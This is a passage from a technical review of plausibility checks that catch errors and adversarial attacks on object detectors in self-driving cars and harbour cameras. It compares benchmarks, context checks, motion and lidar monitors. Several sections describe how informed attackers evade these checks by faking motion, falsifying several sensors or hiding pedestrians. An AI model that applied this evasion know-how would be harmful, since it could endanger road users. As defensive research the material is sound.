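| Altered photographs | Predicted boxes | 0.771 |
| Computer-generated scenes | True boxes and labels | 0.709 |
| Computer-generated scenes | True boxes, predicted labels | 0.587 |

A vehicle does not have true boxes or labels, so 0.771 is the most relevant figure. It is probably too low for a check that must very rarely raise false alarms. The low scores on computer-generated scenes suggest that the check also works poorly on images unlike its training photographs.

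Even the score of 0.980 may overstate how well the method works. As a baseline, Acharya and colleagues used the classifier's confidence to find the odd objects, assuming it would be low for them. This gave an AUC of 0.043, which they took as a sign that confidence is unreliable. But an AUC that far below 0.5 means the ranking was almost perfectly backwards, and reversing it would give 0.957. Confidence alone could therefore separate the altered objects from the rest almost as well as the network did. Perhaps the altered objects were unusually large or unobstructed, much like the subjects that photographers had emphasised in the earlier test.

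The definition of "out of place" was also crude. It counted any laptop, banana or mobile phone outdoors as a violation, although people carry all three outside. A plausibility check for road scenes with rules like these would raise many false alarms.

### When the scene overrides the object

Flagging an object is useful only if the model has noticed it. Results on the 50 changed questions in *ORIC* suggested that vision-language models often fail to notice objects. The models' F1 scores of 58 to 61 were not far above the score of about 50 expected from guessing, since half of the correct answers were "yes" and half "no".

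Li, Ling and colleagues then built a benchmark of 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. For the "yes" questions, they gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a photograph and asked whether a particular smaller object was likely to be there too. They kept objects that were present but that GPT-5 did not rate as likely. For the "no" questions, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to find absent objects that suited the scene. A manual check of 300 questions found errors in 2% and only a borderline conflict between object and scene in another 42%.

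The team tested 18 vision-language models and two open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever objects a user names. The table shows the two best-scoring models and both detectors. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

| Model | Unexpected objects found | Expected but absent objects rejected | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 84.7% | 79.55 |
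| GPT-5 | 70.9% | 88.6% | 78.61 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 91.7% | 55.1% | 72.48 |
| OWLv2 | 63.1% | 81.4% | 72.02 |

The two detectors have almost the same F1 score but would cause very different problems on a road. OWLv2 missed more than a third of the unexpected objects. Grounding DINO found nearly all of them but also reported 45% of the absent objects as present.

The researchers also asked about randomly chosen objects, which helps show how much of the difficulty came from the scene. GPT-5 found 82% of the random objects that were present, compared with 72% of the unexpected ones. Grounding DINO correctly rejected 86% of the random absent objects, but only 53% of the absent objects that suited the scene. Size could explain part of GPT-5's drop, since the unexpected objects came from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. However, GPT-5 found fewer large objects in this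 benchmark than in an older one with ordinary questions (84% compared with 94%), so size is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Li, Ling and colleagues again attribute these errors to scene expectations that override weak evidence from the object itself. When an object is small or blurred, the model relies more on the scene, so it overlooks a train in an office or reports a nonexistent ball on a baseball field. Training can make this worse if it rewards correct guesses but not admitting uncertainty, because the best strategy is then to guess what the scene suggests.

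This strategy works well on most photographs, because scenes usually contain what people expect. The benchmark is deliberately made up of exceptions, so its scores do not measure everyday accuracy. But a safety check is needed mainly for such exceptions, such as a pedestrian on a motorway.

The team further trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same kind, rewarding correct answers, and its macro F1 rose slightly, from 79.55 to 82.79. Most of the gain came from rejecting absent objects, where its success rate rose from 84.7% to 89.8%. The share of unexpected objects it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

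### Hiding the object or hiding the scene

Adding noise to images can help separate the object's influence from the scene's. For *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used image-generation software to replace objects in COCO photographs with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. Their dataset has 18,395 images, including the originals. They marked a region of each image and asked several vision-language models to name the object inside it.

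On average, the models named about 80% of the original objects correctly, and about the same share when the software replaced an object with another of its kind, so the editing itself did not lower accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 50% for different objects that fitted the scene well, and to about 40% for those that fitted moderately or badly. Since most of the drop occurred even with objects that fitted well, poor fit probably explains only a small part of it. Some of the new objects may have been harder to name.

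The noise tests give clearer evidence of the scene's influence. Adding noise to the background helped the models name badly fitting objects, and more noise helped further, because the scene was a distraction for these objects. When Merlo and colleagues added moderate noise to the object instead, accuracy fell to about 50% for the original objects and almost to zero for the different ones. The models could often identify an obscured object from the scene, but only if it belonged there.

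Some models depend on the background more than others. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, asked two models to identify ordinary objects from eight options, first in the full photograph and then with the background replaced by grey. Without the background, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL3.5's fell from 91% to 76%. Hiding the background to get a second opinion that ignores context may therefore make a model more or less accurate.

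The same researchers tested whether each model could infer the scene from the object alone. The models chose the right scene out of eight in 59% and 53% of cases. They did best with objects that appear almost exclusively in one kind of scene, which fits the earlier point that co-occurrence is informative for some objects and nearly useless for others.

Vilas and colleagues also found that a model's answers did not always agree. LLaVA chose a scene that could plausibly contain the object it had named in only 62% of trials, compared with 84% for InternVL. All the objects were in normal settings, so a check that asked one of these models for both answers and flagged every mismatch could raise many alarms about objects that were not out of place. Some of those alarms would still be useful because they would catch cases where the model had named the wrong object.

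### The case for using context

Context is most useful when something blocks the view. King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, tested this on photographs of ten grocery products, partly hidden by other items or shadow, in various places in one home. A standard detector had a precision and recall of 70.3%. They then trained a separate detector for each kind of place, such as the cupboard or the refrigerator, and used another network to recognise the place and choose the detector. Precision and recall rose to 85.5%. On a harder set of litter photographs, the same method raised them from 29.7% to 37.9%.

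Their second method keeps a single detector and adjusts its scores:

new score = detector's score for the product × share of objects in that place that are this product

This raised the grocery result only from 70.3% to 71.0% and lowered the litter result slightly, to 28.6%. It helped more when the detector had trained only on photographs of products on their own, raising the result from 51.1% to 57.4%. Double counting would produce this pattern, since a detector trained on cluttered shelves and refrigerators has already learned what belongs there.

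The formula also has a serious safety flaw. The training photographs contained no cans of chowder in the refrigerator, so the share for chowder there is zero. If someone puts a can in the refrigerator and the detector is 99% sure of it, the new score is 0.99 × 0 = 0, and no amount of visual evidence could make the system report it. A juice box with a detector score of only 1% would score higher, at 0.01 × 0.185 = 0.00185. Replacing the zeros with small positive values would fix the extreme case, but the system would still need very strong evidence to report a rare object.

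King and colleagues found that the detectors with scene context mostly confused products from the same place, such as two kinds of carton from the refrigerator. A plausibility check based on co-occurrence would miss these errors because the wrong label fits the scene as well as the right one. Such a check may therefore catch fewer errors when the detector already uses context.

### The newest models

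The models in these tests are at least a generation old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested current models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them about images. Each question had been answered incorrectly by at least one earlier model. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question six times. They measured whether a model can be relied on to see correctly every time, though they did not specifically test out-of-place objects.

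| Model | Correct on a single try | Whole group correct four times running | The same, for vision groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

In the second and third columns, one wrong answer in 16 counts as a failure. This standard is strict, but a monitor in a car would have to interpret many images every minute, so consistency matters more than the result of a single try.

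Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the cases where a model failed a question. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for getting whole groups right by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

Models also still tend to follow expectations. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail the researchers had changed. This resembles the error with the baseball field with no ball, although here the expectation often comes from a well-known text rather than a scene.

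Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. Kelly and colleagues had checked that this variant was unambiguous and followed the same logic as the others. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some inputs are harder than others. These shared failures weaken the case for using one vision-language model to check another, even when the two come from different companies.

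### From a photograph to a moving car

Most of these photographs show homes and everyday scenes, but one experiment used streets. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes tests of Grounding DINO on photographs of roads with artificial objects added. The detector's misses seemed to depend more on where an object was in the scene than on what it was. When the researchers placed robots at random positions on the road, the misses still formed clusters. This detector may therefore be more likely to miss an ordinary object in a difficult position than a strange one in an easy position, and a check based on what belongs on a road would not reveal that.

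As the car approaches, an object may move out of a part of the image where it is hard to detect, so the detector may find it in a later frame. Small shifts in position also changed the detections in the elephant experiment, so an out-of-place object might flicker in and out of the output on a real drive. Tests on single photographs cannot show whether a motion check would then discard the object as a false detection or a tracker would retain it long enough for the car to brake.

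Acharya and colleagues blamed some of their check's failures on the fact that photographs don't record depth, so an object that looks too large may just be close to the camera. A car with lidar can measure the distance and calculate the object's true size.

These tests give the models help that a driver would not have. Li, Ling and colleagues named an object and asked whether it was there, and Merlo and colleagues marked the region to examine. A car's perception system would have to detect a sofa among everything else in view without such hints, so success in these tests may overstate how well a model would do on the road.

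Odd objects are also far more common in these tests than on roads. Half of the objects that Li, Ling and colleagues asked about were present and unexpected, or at least borderline. A vehicle may drive for hours without meeting an odd object, so researchers need long recordings of normal driving to estimate how many false alarms a check would raise. To find out whether slowing down for an alarm prevents a collision or causes one, they need a test in which the car can respond.

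## Experiments with deliberate attacks on object detectors

Many tests of plausibility checks use deliberate attacks on object detectors, because attacks let researchers produce thousands of errors and know the correct output in each case. Ordinary errors are too rare on the road to collect at that rate.

The results may not carry over to ordinary errors. An attack can leave unusual patterns in an image, which may make it easier to catch than an ordinary error. But an attacker who knows about a check can search for errors that will pass it. Results also vary with the type of attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) concludes that each defence of an object detector resists particular attacks and that no universal solution exists.

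### SCEME: a context profile for every region

Li and colleagues call their stop-sign check SCEME. It works with Faster R-CNN, a detector whose first stage proposes candidate regions and whose second stage gives each one a class or dismisses it as background. SCEME then tests every region:

1. It links all the regions in a graph and adds one node for the scene as a whole.
2. Each region receives information from the other nodes. The network learns how much weight to give each neighbour, based on its position, size and appearance.
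3. Components called gates control how far this information changes the region's own features. The features and the gate values together form the region's context profile.
4. SCEME passes the profile to an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. There is one auto-encoder per class, and SCEME picks the one for the class that the detector reported.
5. If the rebuilt profile differs too much from the original, SCEME raises an alarm.

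Each auto-encoder is trained on a single class, so it reconstructs typical profiles of that class well and other profiles badly. If an attack makes the detector report a stop sign as a speed limit sign, SCEME sends the sign's profile to the speed-limit auto-encoder. Few of that auto-encoder's training profiles were shaped by a stop line and a crossing, so the reconstruction error is high.

The auto-encoder for background checks regions where an attack has hidden an object. When an attack makes the detector overlook a pedestrian, the detector's first stage has usually still marked the region, and the region's profile differs from that of empty road. Fewer than 1% of the hiding attacks left no region to test. However, this method needs a two-stage detector, and many driving systems use one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which do not produce these regions.

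Li and colleagues tested SCEME on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, a similar collection of photographs. They attacked one object or patch of background at a time. The table gives AUCs for one set of attacks on COCO, where SCEME had enough examples to train auto-encoders for only 11 of the 80 classes. "Region features only" means the auto-encoders received no gate values.

| Effect of the attack | Simple co-occurrence statistics | Region features only | Full SCEME |
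|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 0.605 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Hidden object | – | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Invented object | – | 0.810 | 0.886 |

In a second set of attacks on COCO, full SCEME scored between 0.968 and 0.989. The simple statistics scored 0.546 for wrong classes, close to chance. They could not be used for hidden or invented objects, because background has no co-occurrence statistics.

### How much of SCEME's success comes from context

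For hidden objects, the region's own features give a score of 0.976, and adding explicit context raises it by only 0.008. Context adds more for wrong classes (0.058) and invented objects (0.076), but most of the score still comes from the features.

The high scores could come from the context that the detector has learned, or from the attack, if it gives a region features that no real object of the reported class would have. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high reconstruction error can reflect a mismatch in appearance, in context or in both. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters on the road because, when a detector misreads a dirty stop sign, the wrong label may still clash with the stop line beside it, but there are no traces of an attack to detect.

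Some of the same researchers later found signs that SCEME depends heavily on appearance. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that caused a peacock to be detected as a boat and a horse as a dining table. Neither label fit its scene, yet SCEME missed both attacks. Yin and colleagues suspect that its auto-encoders relied more on visual features than on context.

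Explicit context is more valuable when the check must raise very few false alarms, and the AUC largely conceals this. Li and colleagues altered 1,000 stop signs so that the detector misread every one, then measured how many SCEME caught at different thresholds:

| False alarm rate | Caught with region features only | Caught by full SCEME |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 64% | 74% |
| 10% | 91% | 93% |

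The gate values raise the share of attacks caught by 21 percentage points at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but make little difference at 10%. The full version therefore has an advantage at the strict settings a road vehicle would need.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% is less strict than it looks, because it applies to each region. An image with 300 ordinary regions would produce 0.3 false alarms on average. These would probably come in clusters, since many regions cover the same object.

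An attack on one object can also cause a false alarm about another. In one photograph, the detector misidentified a horse, which changed the context of a nearby person enough for SCEME to flag the person too. Li and colleagues report that this rarely happened. If the system suppressed flagged detections, though, an error about a horse could remove a correctly detected person.

### SCENE-BERT: a scene written as a sentence

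SCEME uses Faster R-CNN's internal features, so engineers would have to retrain it whenever they changed the detector. Yin and colleagues designed SCENE-BERT, a check that needs only the detector's list of objects. It divides the image into a three-by-three grid and writes each object as a "word" made up of its class and grid cell. The words for all the objects form a sentence.

SCENE-BERT then trains a language model to fill in words hidden from sentences about ordinary photographs, so that it learns which words belong together. To check a new image, SCENE-BERT hides each word of its description in turn and records the probability the model gives the original word. The lowest of these probabilities is the image's score, and a score below the threshold raises an alarm.

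The next table shows what might happen after different errors in a street scene with a traffic light, a bus and a person. It uses invented probabilities and an alarm threshold of 0.05. The words would also include positions, which the table leaves out.

| Objects reported | Probability of each word when hidden | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, bus, person (correct) | 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.25 |
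| Traffic light, bus, sink (person misread) | 0.12, 0.10, 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Traffic light, bus (person hidden) | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.27 |

The sink triggers an alarm and also lowers the scores of the bus and the traffic light, because a sink rarely indicates a street scene. But when the detector misses the person, the remaining sentence describes an ordinary street and scores slightly higher than the correct report.

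SCENE-BERT had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for misclassified and invented objects across two detectors and both photo collections. For hidden objects, the AUC was 0.74 on PASCAL VOC but only 0.55 on COCO, barely better than guessing. COCO photographs contain 7.7 objects on average, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, so losing one object usually leaves many others that still fit together. A method that ignores context and compares the detector's output before and after simplifying the image had an AUC of 0.74 for hidden objects on COCO with Faster R-CNN.

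A hidden object can still leave a gap in the sentence describing the scene if another object depends on it. Yin and colleagues give the example of a watch, which should be on a person or a table. A busy street offers few such clues, because seeing some pedestrians doesn't imply that there should be one more.

SCENE-BERT did far better on misclassified objects than the simple co-occurrence statistics did in the SCEME experiment. The two tests are not directly comparable, because one scored whole images and the other regions. Still, the size of the difference suggests that a good model of which objects appear together, and roughly where, can extract much more information than simple statistics. Position contributed to the advantage, since all three kinds of attack became harder to detect when SCENE-BERT ignored the grid cells.

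The mistakes were predictable for a check that uses only class and position. It accepted a person misread as a horse because another person was in the picture and people often appear with horses. It also accepted a keyboard misread as a laptop next to a real laptop, and raised a false alarm about a real boat near a cow. Yin and colleagues suggest extending the training data, perhaps with ordinary written text, to reduce such false alarms. That might teach the model more combinations, but an attacker can use each unusual combination it learns to accept.

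### Whether errors that fit the scene do less harm

Yin and colleagues accept that SCENE-BERT cannot detect an error that fits its surroundings, but argue that such errors are likely to be less disruptive. For example, a self-driving vehicle that mistakes a bus for a car is still unlikely to hit it, whereas one that falsely detects a stop sign in the middle of an open road could cause a disaster.

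The argument works for the bus because a vehicle should avoid buses and cars alike, but it fails wherever two labels fit the same scene and require different actions. For example, red and green traffic lights appear beside the same objects, as do speed limit signs for 30 and 80. Yin and colleagues also suggest that misreading a stop sign as a yield sign may not cause an accident. That is plausible at a junction with a clear view, but less so where a wall hides the crossing traffic.

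Hidden objects are a more serious counterexample. As Yin and colleagues point out, hiding one person in a group barely changes the context, but the car could still hit that person. Even if most errors that fit the scene were minor, an attacker could choose the few serious ones.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied uncrewed boats that attack ships or harbours while looking like fishing boats or pleasure craft. Such a boat fits in among small craft near a port, but labelling it harmless could be a harbour camera's worst error. The harm from a wrong label depends on what the system does in response, and co-occurrence does not measure that.

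### GhostBusters: light, context, surface and depth

A projected image can match a real object in shape and colour while differing from it physically. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, showed that a Tesla Model X would brake for a projected pedestrian and stop in the middle of a road for a sign that flashed up in a billboard advertisement. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system. Their check, GhostBusters, looks for the physical differences using one camera and four small networks:

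- The context network receives the area around the object, with the object itself blanked out, and judges whether such an object belongs there.
- The surface network receives only the object and looks for patterns that should not be on it, such as bricks or leaves.
- The light network receives the object's brightness without its colours.
- The depth network receives the movement of pixels between two consecutive frames, which gives clues to the object's shape and distance.

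A fifth network combines values from an inner layer of each of the other four, rather than their yes-or-no outputs, so several weak signs can together trigger an alarm.

For the test, the researchers filmed real road signs in a city and 40 types of phantom sign on nine surfaces. GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without flagging any real sign. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a patent application for the same system, gives results for the networks separately and in combination:

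| Networks used | Phantoms caught with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

On its own, the context network is almost useless at this setting, because a phantom sign in a plausible place does not look out of context. Removing it from the full set lowers the detection rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Adding it to the surface network alone, however, raises the detection rate from 79.6% to 98.6%. Context can therefore be good supporting evidence, though it is nearly redundant here when the other physical evidence is available.

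Small differences in this table mean little. Adding the light network to the surface network reduces the detection rate from 79.6% to zero, even though it adds information. This is probably because the threshold must allow no false alarms, so a single real sign with an extreme score can push it so high that the check catches nothing.

The researchers also set the threshold to give no false alarms on the test images, and images from new roads could still produce some. Even if they had set it on separate images, finding no false alarms among 3,000 real signs would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000.

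The patent application justifies the strict setting by the danger of ignoring a real sign or failing to avoid a real obstacle, which means the designers expected the system to ignore objects it flagged. If the vehicle responded cautiously instead, it could tolerate a few more false alarms, but an attacker could still use a phantom to slow it.

### PercepGuard: a label compared with its motion

A car that the detector labels as a person usually still moves like a car. PercepGuard, the check by Man and colleagues, uses this to detect misclassification. It describes each box in the object's track by its height, its width and the two coordinates of its centre. A recurrent neural network processes these measurements one frame at a time, updating a summary of the track that it uses to predict the object's class. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

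If an attack makes the detector label the car ahead as a "person" while both vehicles travel at 40 miles per hour, the car's box still stays near the middle of the image and is wider than it is tall. A pedestrian's box is usually narrow and drifts towards the edge as the vehicle drives past. The network therefore predicts "car", and the mismatch with the detector's label triggers an alarm.

Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with SCEME on attacks that made the detector mistake cars for people. A check that examines one frame at a time could easily accept this error, because a person in front of the vehicle might be crossing the road. PercepGuard caught 98% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of about 5%, and adjusting its threshold gave a better balance between detections and false alarms than SCEME offered. SCEME's performance varied more with the number of objects in the scene.

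Man and colleagues then fed SCEME's region features, collected over five frames, into the kind of network PercepGuard uses. This version caught 98% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3%. They also tried the gate values, SCEME's explicit record of context, which had helped it at strict thresholds. With the gate values, alone or together with the region features, the network labelled fewer than 40% of ordinary tracks correctly. Man and colleagues think the region features already contain the useful context. The gate values may also have given the network too many inputs for the available training data.

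On recorded driving, PercepGuard caught more than 99% of attacks by people who did not know about it, with false alarms on 5% of tracks. It needed about five frames to predict reliably. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds by assuming 30 frames per second, but the recordings had five frames per second, so the first and fifth frames were 0.8 seconds apart. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 22 metres in that time. If the frames were closer together, five of them would capture less movement, so the network might need more frames.

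How well the check works also depends on where its training data came from. When Man and colleagues trained it on simulated driving and tested it on real recordings, the false alarm rate rose to 17%. They advise giving a version trained on American roads further training before using it in Britain.

The researchers also tested PercepGuard outdoors, driving one vehicle behind another while making the detector misidentify the vehicle in front. PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 attacks. Both misses happened at 2 miles per hour, when the vehicle ahead was moving at a pedestrian's speed. In these two cases, the argument that plausible errors do less harm holds, because a needless stop at walking pace has only minor consequences. Human drivers controlled both vehicles and the researchers ran the check on the recordings afterwards, so the trials do not show what a self-driving car would have done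 after an alarm.

Man and colleagues recommend sending the planner a warning instead of an instruction to ignore the object. This suits an attack that makes the detector label a car as a person, because the object is real even though the label is wrong. The planner still has to avoid the object, but can stop predicting that it will move like a pedestrian.

### Attackers who know about the check

The results for SCEME and SCENE-BERT come from tests in which attackers tried to fool the detector but not the check. Attackers who know of a co-occurrence check have often defeated it. Yin and colleagues expected context to make attacks harder, because the attacker must satisfy an additional condition, but they did not measure by how much.

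Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard against attackers who knew every detail of it and tried to change both the object's label and the apparent shape and motion of its box. On recorded driving, the share of attacks that PercepGuard caught fell to 85.67% in the worst of the main tests. Because some attacks failed to fool the object detector, about 12.6% succeeded against both the detector and PercepGuard.

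Such an attacker can exploit the ambiguity of motion seen by a camera. When one car follows another at 30 miles per hour, the car in front hardly moves in the follower's camera image. A pedestrian in front of a stationary car may look just as still. If the attacker can also make the front car's bounding box look tall and narrow, its track may pass for a pedestrian's. Knowing the following car's speed resolves the ambiguity, because no pedestrian can keep pace with a car at 30 miles per hour.

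Man and colleagues therefore added the vehicle's speed and the object's relative speed as inputs. They tested this version in simulation and varied which sensors the attacker could falsify.

| Test | Sensors the attacker falsified | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving, boxes only | Camera | 85.67% |
| Simulated driving, boxes and speeds | Camera | 99.35% |
| Simulated driving, boxes and speeds | Camera and lidar | 97.88% |
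| Simulated driving, boxes and speeds | Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% |
| Simulated driving, boxes and speeds | All three | 72.74% |

The rise from 85.67% to 99.35% probably overstates the benefit of the speeds, because the two tests used different data and the simulation had only three classes of object instead of five. The other rows are a fairer comparison. They suggest that the vehicle's own speed matters more than the relative speed, which the network can partly infer from changes in the size of the box.

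An attacker who controlled every input did better against the version with speeds than the camera-only attacker did against the version without them. Man and colleagues attribute this to the larger network being easier to attack, but they consider such a coordinated attack extremely difficult in practice. Speeds are useful because they are hard to fake, but adding them did not reduce false alarms in normal driving, which stayed at about 8% in the simulation.

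In a further test with recorded driving, the attacker could influence most of the scene instead of only the target vehicle, and PercepGuard caught just 42% of attacks. In the simulation, where it also had the speeds, it caught 97%. Neither figure measures how often such attackers will appear, but the 42% is a reason not to quote the 85.67% as a lower limit.

### A second sensor at sea

Reifschneider's work from November 2026 applies PercepGuard's idea to boats and makes it harder to deceive. PercepGuard takes both the label and the motion from the camera, unless engineers add speeds. Reifschneider's harbour system takes the label from a camera but measures the motion with radar, so an attacker who makes a boat look like a pleasure craft must also make it move like one.

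The check measures how quickly a boat is closing in on the protected site and raises an alarm if the rate exceeds a simple limit for the class of boat that the camera reported. Reifschneider set the limits using about a week of recorded traffic from the American coast. For the attacks, he took recordings of harmless boats and replaced the last part of each track with a simulated approach.

The check caught 94% to 95% of boats that were disguised as pleasure craft and approached directly at moderate speed. A limit on speed alone caught 12%, because many real pleasure craft travel just as fast. The attacker's combination of speed and direction is what's unusual. The best of the more elaborate statistical models caught about 80%, so the simple check also worked better against this kind of approach.

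Using both limits together produced false alarms in 4.9% of all harmless encounters and 12.3% of those with pleasure craft. An attacker would presumably pose as the type of boat that causes the most false alarms, since defenders are likely to trust those alarms least. Attacks are so rare that nearly all alarms would be false in any case. The closing-rate check flagged 27% of the test boats before the simulated attack began, partly because the recordings suitable for the test came from boats that passed unusually close to the site.

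Attackers who know the limits can stay below both, but they then take longer to arrive, which gives the defenders more time to notice them even if the check raises no alarm. These results come from simulated attacks and use position reports from ships' transponders in place of radar. Real radar tracks may be noisier, and the system would also have to match each one to the right boat in the camera image.

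### Two models for one image

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two reports match if they overlap by enough and have the same label. The check calculates the share of each model's reports that have a match, then combines the two shares using the harmonic mean:

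consistency = 2 × detector's share × segmentation model's share / (sum of the two shares)

If the detector reports 10 objects, the segmentation model reports 8, and 6 of them match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and the consistency is about 0.67. A low value means the models disagree, and it triggers an alarm for the whole image.

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 driving images and tested 30 pairs of models. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most were above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. When an informed attacker tried to make both models give the same wrong answers, the AUC was still about 0.95. These results are stronger than SCENE-BERT's, but the attacks were also much more destructive, removing nearly all of the target model's accuracy so that its output no longer resembled the scene.

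A more selective attack could be far harder to detect this way. Suppose the segmentation model finds ten pedestrians and an attack hides one of them from the detector. All nine of the detector's reports match, and so do nine of the segmentation model's ten, so the consistency is about 0.95. For one of the tested pairs, the average on unaltered images was 0.91, so an alarm threshold below that average would miss the hidden pedestrian. A check that reported each unmatched object separately would be more likely to detect the attack, but ordinary disagreements between the models would then cause false alarms.

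The best pairs consisted of models with similar designs. Attacks on one model transferred easily to the other but damaged its output differently, so the two disagreed. This is a good reason to choose similar models against these attacks, but not against ordinary errors, because similar models are likely to overlook the same objects and the check raises no alarm when they agree.

### Objects that disappear

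Several of these checks struggle with hidden objects, and a second source of evidence is the most promising remedy. In Reifschneider's tests, attacks on the camera's detector hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts but never turned a hostile label into a harmless one in 420 tested configurations. Radar would still show a hidden boat, so a rule that flags any radar track without a matching camera detection should catch it. Reifschneider assumed such a rule was in place and did not test it separately.

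*AdROD* (2026) describes a defence for self-driving cars that uses an object's past as the second source. A Kalman filter tracks each object and predicts where it should appear next. If the detector suddenly loses an object, the system runs additional detectors to look for it. If the main detector soon finds the object again, the system treats the gap as a normal fluctuation and resumes ordinary tracking. Running the additional detectors only when needed saves computing power.

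This also limits the damage from a false alarm. If the lost object was a ghost, the additional detectors will usually find nothing, and the system eventually gives a warning and switches them off. But it does the same if the object is real and none of the detectors can find it. The defence also needs at least a brief track, so it relies on attacks in the physical world often being imperfect, which means the detector still detects the object now and then. If the detector has never reported a pedestrian, there is no track to break off, and the additional detectors stay switched off.

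## Motion, geometry and sensor checks on recorded driving

A pedestrian the detector has never reported still reflects laser pulses, so a monitor that reads the lidar points directly can detect something solid where the object list shows empty road. This works whether the detector failed because of an attack or for an ordinary reason, such as an unusual pose or a badly chosen confidence threshold.

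Researchers mostly study ordinary faults by replaying recorded drives in which people have labeled the real objects. Some also add faults to correct data or use simulated scenes.

### Comparing the object list with raw lidar points

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, describe a monitor from Intel Labs that checks the object list in five steps:

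1. It divides the area around the car into square cells, each half a metre wide, and discards lidar points from the ground or from things the car can pass under.
2. Each remaining point raises the probability that its cell is occupied.
3. The monitor draws every reported object onto this grid, slightly enlarged to allow for measurement error.
4. It finds the highest probability among the cells that each object covers. If this is below 0.8, the object counts as a ghost.
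5. If a cell that no object covers has a probability above 0.8, the monitor reports a missed object.

An invented example shows the three possible results:

| Place | Highest probability of occupancy | Reported object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane ahead | 0.95 | Car | Consistent |
| Lane to the left | 0.10 | Car | Ghost object |
| Beside the kerb | 0.90 | None | Missed object |

If a detector reports two cars in two lanes but misses an object beside the kerb, a check that uses only the object list finds both cars plausible and cannot flag the missing object. A lidar grid reveals it because the lidar measures that place whether or not the detector reports anything there. The grid also needs no training examples of the object, so a sofa on a motorway is no harder to detect this way than a car of the same size.

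Buerkle and colleagues tested the grid by moving the objects in correct object lists further from the car. On nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives, the monitor detected about 90% of the larger shifts. In most of the cases it missed, other objects hid the object from the lidar. Shifts towards the car are harder to detect, but they usually make the car more cautious.

### Checking whether the motion is possible

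The grid contains only positions, so the same monitor has a second part to catch wrong speeds. This part calculates each object's acceleration and turn rate from two successive reports and predicts its next position. It raises an alarm if the object speeds up or brakes by more than 7 metres per second squared, turns more than 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds, or appears too far from the predicted position. This check tests whether any road user could move that way, whereas PercepGuard tests whether the motion fits the object's reported class.

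The check works much better on sudden errors than on lasting ones. Suppose each speed measurement is uncertain by 1 metre per second and reports arrive every 0.1 seconds. The smallest sudden speed error that the acceleration limit can reveal is then

7 × 0.1 + √2 × 1 ≈ 2.1 metres per second

A lasting speed error produces no false acceleration. If the reported speed is always 3 metres per second too high, the predicted position is only 0.3 metres off after 0.1 seconds, which measurement error can easily hide. In tests with CARLA, a driving simulator, the check reliably caught sudden speed errors above 2 metres per second but lasting ones only above 6. Buerkle and colleagues had aimed for a threshold of 3, roughly the difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one. A lasting error between 3 and 6 metres per second can therefore go undetected by both parts of the monitor.

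Allowing for measurement error also helps keep the acceleration test from rejecting correct reports of hard braking. A car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared loses 0.9 metres per second in 0.1 seconds, which the test would accept. A car that hits a wall can lose far more than 2.1 metres per second in that time, so the test might reject a correct measurement in an emergency, as the monitor on Flight 903 did.

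In simulation, the motion check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. With 30 objects updated ten times a second, that could still mean 1.5 false alarms a second.

However, the monitor is fast. On a low-power processor of a kind that could meet automotive safety standards, the grid took 18 milliseconds on average and the motion check took 13 milliseconds for about 30 objects. New sensor data typically arrives every 50 to 100 milliseconds.

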